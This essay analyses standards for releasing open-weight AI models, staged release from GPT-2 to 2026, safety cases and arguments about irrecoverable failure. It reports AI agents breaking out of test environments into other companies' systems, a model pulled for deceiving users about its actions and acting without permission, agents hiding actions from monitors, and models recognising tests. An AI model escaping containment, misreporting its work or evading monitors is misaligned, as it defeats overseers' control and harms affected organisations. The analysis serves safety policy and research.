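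Zhang is less confident, because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems that most need protection. He cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. Even if Zhang is right about the overall balance, some defenders will need open weights. A developer could give the weights to approved security teams without publishing them, but a company under attack may not be on the approved list.

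The economic benefits are probably large, though nobody has measured them well. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science brings the EU economy €65 to 95 billion a year and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national output in the long run. They offer these figures, which cover research and ordinary software, only as hints of what open-weight AI might do.

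If a model adds little risk because people can already download one that is almost as capable, it may add little benefit for the same reason. A developer that uses this argument to dismiss the harm should not then claim the whole value of open AI as the benefit of its own release. But a model can add more benefit than risk. For example, it might be much better than existing models at a neglected language and no better at biology, which would be a good reason to publish it.

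### Three proposed standards

| Standard | What the developer must show | If it cannot show this |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Enough evidence of safety for the degree of access it wants to give | It gives narrower access, for example only to approved researchers |
| Risk zones | That the model, including versions other people might make of it, poses no more risk than society can absorb | It restricts or delays access, or suspends the release |
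| Refusal above a threshold | That the model stays below a set level of dangerous ability even after attackers have altered it | It does not publish the weights |

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release. Most models could remain freely available, but researchers would need approval to download a model that exceeded safety thresholds and still had clear scientific value. Other researchers could use it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This would preserve much of the benefit to research, and the UK Biobank already gives scientists access to sensitive medical data in a similar way. But one dishonest or careless researcher could make an approved download public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. The proposal also does not say where the thresholds should lie. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting them, and accept that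 some future models may be too dangerous for any tier.

Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, divide releases into green, yellow and red zones. They ask where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after the most capable attackers had altered it, and how well society could cope. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same weights might therefore become acceptable once laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check every order. They also propose reviewing the combined effect of successive releases, which partly answers the objection about the moving baseline.

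Other parts of the proposal are weaker. Tse and colleagues want only light checks for models well below the ability of the best closed ones. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model well below them could still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier. The proposal also leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That seems hasty after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI could stop its agents only because it controlled the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in rules it can meet. It did apply some of the approach to its own GLM-5.3 in August, first letting approved security partners test the model, then giving more people hosted access,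 and publishing the weights last.

Refusing to publish any model above a danger threshold is the simplest standard and the one least affected by what rivals do. OpenAI applied something close to it when it tested whether an altered gpt-oss would reach its High capability threshold. The standard is hardest to defend after someone else has published an equally dangerous model, because withholding a second one then protects few people. An exception for such cases would be reasonable if the developer had to show that the earlier model was as dangerous after similar alterations. General test scores should not be enough, because otherwise each developer could use a slightly weaker predecessor to justify publishing a slightly stronger model.

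None of these standards binds the whole industry. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. According to Zhang, British and American government bodies recognise that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose such restrictions. A company that refuses to publish a dangerous model may therefore see a competitor publish a similar one after hardly any testing. Özcan and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot verify whether a company has followed its own safety policy. To check a claim about altered versions of a model, auditors would need access to its weights before they are published.

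## Learning from staged release, and failures that allow no second try

*Staged release* means widening access step by step and deciding after each step whether to continue. A developer might start with its own staff, then admit a few hundred customers, then anyone with an account. Developers hope to find unexpected problems while few people have access and the system can still be withdrawn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this won't work for the most powerful AI systems, because the first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again.

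### GPT-2: nine months between the smallest and the largest model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It withheld the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

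*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI hoped experience with a smaller model would inform the decision about the next one, and that everyone else would have time to adapt. In May OpenAI also published samples of text from all four models, so researchers could practise detecting the output of models they did not yet have. Four outside groups studied the models under special agreements. Cornell University, for example, looked at how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists might use the model.

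OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and this talk had declined by mid-May. They found no large-scale misuse. Programmers and writers were already using the smaller models to complete code and correct grammar.

This was decent evidence about amateurs, who discuss their plans in public, but hardly any about governments and organised criminals, who Solaiman and colleagues admit are difficult to observe. Waiting was also becoming less useful, because students elsewhere had replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model. OpenAI could still decide against the next stage, but every stage put weights on the internet that it could not take back.

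### GPT-3: a release that OpenAI could narrow again

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, a much more capable model, and in June 2020 began giving selected developers access through its own servers. It gave three reasons: the service would earn money, smaller companies could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Nobody could predict what people would build with the model, so a release that OpenAI could adjust seemed "inherently safer".

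In the early stages of GPT-3's release, OpenAI ran a private test, reviewed what each customer planned to do, limited how much text a customer could generate, and ran small pilots of unfamiliar uses. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the results. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people it caught misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that help spread misleading content might be the greater danger.

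Some of these uses may be too rare for a small test to reveal. If one user in 50,000 has a particular harmful idea, a test with 1,000 users has about a 2 per cent chance of including such a person, and a stage with 150,000 users has about a 95 per cent chance. OpenAI later removed the waiting list, which it said its progress on safeguards had made possible.

Control over access also helped with more serious misuse. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its later models. The company could not have detected or disrupted them if it had published the models' weights.

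OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in concluding that selling access is also the safest way to learn. But it also reports its own mistakes, such as filtering GPT-3's training data too little, and the surprises it describes are specific enough to be credible. The harm from those surprises, such as medical spam, was also limited enough that discovering them by experience was tolerable.

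Staged release depends on the developer keeping control throughout. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. The choice of early users also matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose them. A developer might otherwise pick too narrow a group, and testers might keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access.

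### GPT-6 Astra and the pauses of 2026

By 2026 the stages had become much shorter and the possible harm much greater. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the criteria a risk must meet for the company to prepare for it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers sudden harm as well as irreversible harm. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds that models with "Critical" capability also need them during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

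On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 3 September it began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations, and access for paying ChatGPT users was due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

People can notice within a few days that a model gives absurd answers, but it takes longer to discover that a criminal group has built a business on it. So the limit on hacking requests is probably the more useful protection. OpenAI can relax the limit for one customer at a time, and tighten it again, while everyone else uses the model for ordinary work.

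That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test before release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's conclusion that as models improve, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow". In August, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

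Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to gather more evidence of *alignment* (that a model acts as its developers intend). OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Staff had let the test continue after the warning in June, but the new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

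These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

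The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

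### The model that OpenAI did not release

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the reasons. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, not always telling users truthfully what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

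This is about the best result that staged release can produce. Internal tests found a fault and the company cancelled the product, so no customer had to discover the problem. The decision was made easier because a model that misreports its own actions is a bad product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. The decision would be harder if customers loved the model and it was dangerous only to other people.

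The tests also showed that a small upgrade can make a model behave worse. A developer that had inferred from GPT-6 Astra's record that the next version would behave as well would have been wrong.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring evidence even earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The proposal concerns training, whereas Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie safety cases to deployment in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

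The documentation would have to address how the training shapes the model's behaviour, what contains the model, and who or what is watching it. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
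3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

The dissent is close to the "red team" that Ord and colleagues recommended for physics experiments, and under the last step a safety case can expire. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company also calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

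In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

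OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. That criticism seems fair, though letting outsiders publish unfavourable findings is already considerably better than leaving a company to judge its own evidence.

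OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Staged release now begins earlier than it did with GPT-2, long before the public hears of a model.

### The argument from a single chance

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the opposing case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument against learning by stages runs roughly like this:

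1. If a system can overpower its makers, nobody can correct it after it fails, because it can prevent the correction.
2. The way a system behaves while it is weaker may not predict how it will behave once it is that strong.
3. Staged release provides evidence only about systems that are still too weak to overpower anyone.
4. Staged release therefore cannot supply the evidence that matters.

The conclusion does not strictly follow. If weaker systems may not predict the behaviour of stronger ones, evidence from them is unreliable but not necessarily worthless. How unreliable it is depends on facts about AI systems that people disagree about.

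### Whether several safeguards could hold

The claim that nobody could correct a system that has overpowered its makers is nearly true by definition. People dispute whether a developer would ever face such a system. That depends on the developer's defences as well as the system's abilities, just as a thief who can open any ordinary lock may still fail against a bank with guards, cameras and a time lock.

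OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or at least raise an alarm. If four layers each fail 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four fail together about once in 160,000 attempts. But if there is a 1 per cent chance of a weakness that defeats all four at once, the total risk is about 1 per cent, and improving the layers in other ways would barely reduce it.

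An able opponent looks for that sort of weakness. The 2026 reviews found ways out of OpenAI's sealed environments and a way to hide actions from its monitors, and an agent that knew of both could have combined them. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models are trained similarly to the models they guard against, they may have the same blind spots or may fail to report what they see.

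Safeguards may also weaken without any attack. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that companies will take people out of the loop once people no longer contribute to the work, because rivals that do so will be faster. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have conceded part of the case, warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

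Layers of protection are therefore a good answer for systems somewhat more capable than today's. But the calculation depends almost entirely on whether the layers would fail separately or together, and nobody knows which would happen with a system far more capable than its makers.

### What a weaker system can reveal

A common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that capability grows gradually. Suppose a system needs 100 points on some scale to escape all control, and each new model gains five. Before anyone builds the model with 100 points, developers will have studied one with 95, and there is little reason to expect such similar models to behave very differently. If capability jumped from 60 to 100, the earlier evidence would be much less useful.

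The reply has merit, but a small increase in ability can still be enough to give a model a realistic chance of escape. A model with 95 points would fail if it tried, and it may behave well only for that reason. Developers also have no such scale. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), from the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that no reliable method exists to determine a system's abilities before training, or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards. If the measurements can be wrong by ten points, developers may not know which model is the first that could escape.

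Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Let π be the probability, before any tests, that a model would do serious harm if it could get away with it. Let *r* be the probability that such a model recognises every test and behaves well for the occasion. After a very long series of clean results, the probability that the model is dangerous is still about

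π*r* / (π*r* + 1 − π)

If π is 20 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent, this comes to 11 per cent, and further tests of the same kind will not reduce it. If *r* is 5 per cent, the figure is about 1 per cent. Beyond a certain point, developers gain more from tests that models can't recognise than from more tests of the same kind. In line with this, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which a run may not proceed.

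The guidelines also warn against showing a model's written reasoning to the automated graders that assign rewards. The model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, and monitors that read it would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

The events of 2026 are some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares here, because they showed that weak systems reveal some of their faults. Agents broke into other companies' systems when they had no prospect of overpowering anyone, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests. Little of this would have happened if faulty systems always behaved well until they were strong enough to win. But developers can remove only the faults they see, and a model that passes after several rounds of correction may have become safe or just better at passing.

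### Whether small failures teach enough

Writing in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, two long-standing defenders of technological progress criticised the debate. They compare that summer's incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn when it will fail. They write that every well-known incident involved models in training or testing, and that they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products sold with reasonable safeguards.

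They also offer an ordinary explanation for the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had cheated undetected during training and been rewarded for it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. If that is right, developers know what to fix.

Evidence suggests that such repairs help. After the July incident OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal use of its models with tools, and by November it was training its leading models without any live connection to the internet. But a test flight takes place over empty land, with a crew who accepted the risk. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations, none of which had agreed to take part in a test, about unauthorised activity by its agents.

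Small failures also teach less when the large failure would be of a different kind. Engineers who study a break-in caused by a configuration error learn about configuration, but they may learn little about a system that finds weaknesses no engineer has thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that they would expect current products to behave well, because those products are too weak to gain anything by misbehaving on a large scale. Good behaviour in current products therefore fits both views and gives no reason to prefer either.

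Staged release can still provide strong evidence for stopping when an early stage goes badly, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a good early result is a much weaker reason to go on to a system that nobody could recall. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a clean record doesn't establish safety at that last step, but they go too far if they mean that the earlier stages provide no evidence about it.

### The criticism of catastrophe forecasts

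The two critics in Breakthrough Journal object mainly to estimates of the probability that AI will end humanity. They want people to examine how each disaster would actually happen, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that look precise. They cite a 2025 RAND study that, by their account, ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to cause it. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over factories to heat the climate could not use them to build more warheads.

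The objection is a good one, and it applies to the 10 per cent that Soares attributes to optimists in the field, because that figure comes with no concrete path. It is weaker against the argument from a single chance, which concerns what would follow if a system could overpower its makers and includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build one. Anyone who uses that argument to justify a ban has to supply the estimate, and the critics can then reasonably demand a concrete path.

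They also call extinction the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. So they are more worried about the risks than they first seem. They accept that software can do terrible damage without having a will, and they think too little of the debate has been about how people might misuse it.

### Conditions for building superintelligence

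Several public statements specify what people should know before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Hours earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the US Congress for binding rules, according to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*.

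| Proposal | What it would hold back | What must happen first | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure |
| Altman and Brockman | Models above agreed levels of ability | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | Left open |
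| Amodei | The use of an advanced new model to improve its successors | An initial wait of 60 to 90 days, alongside compulsory risk assessments and tests | Government agencies or authorised independent bodies |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires the most knowledge. It answers Yudkowsky and Soares directly, because it requires the evidence before the irreversible step. Its weaknesses are that scientists can agree and be wrong, and that they might never agree, in which case the prohibition would be permanent, much like the requirement of full understanding in the World Charter for Nature.

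Altman and Brockman ask for something developers are more likely to be able to show. Their first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what a model does, which becomes harder as models improve. This is a sensible place to start because good monitoring could reveal that a model has recognised a test, but monitoring doesn't guarantee that anyone could stop a model after seeing what it was doing.

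OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. According to a Greek news report on OpenAI's proposal, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A developer's model could become considerably more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold.

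None of these proposals binds anyone yet. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reports that Altman had already explained in September that pacing progress does not mean stopping it. A columnist in Mint doubts that a voluntary halt like the one on mirror bacteria could work for AI. He argues that the halt held because no commercial money was involved, few people worked on the bacteria, no state had staked its position on them, the pioneers were willing to give up their own work, and the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. One successful halt can't show that all five are necessary, but commercial money alone makes voluntary restraint much harder, and OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

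Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would at least apply to every company at once. It would help only if somebody could learn enough in that time to change the decision, and Apollo's first assessment inside OpenAI will take four months.
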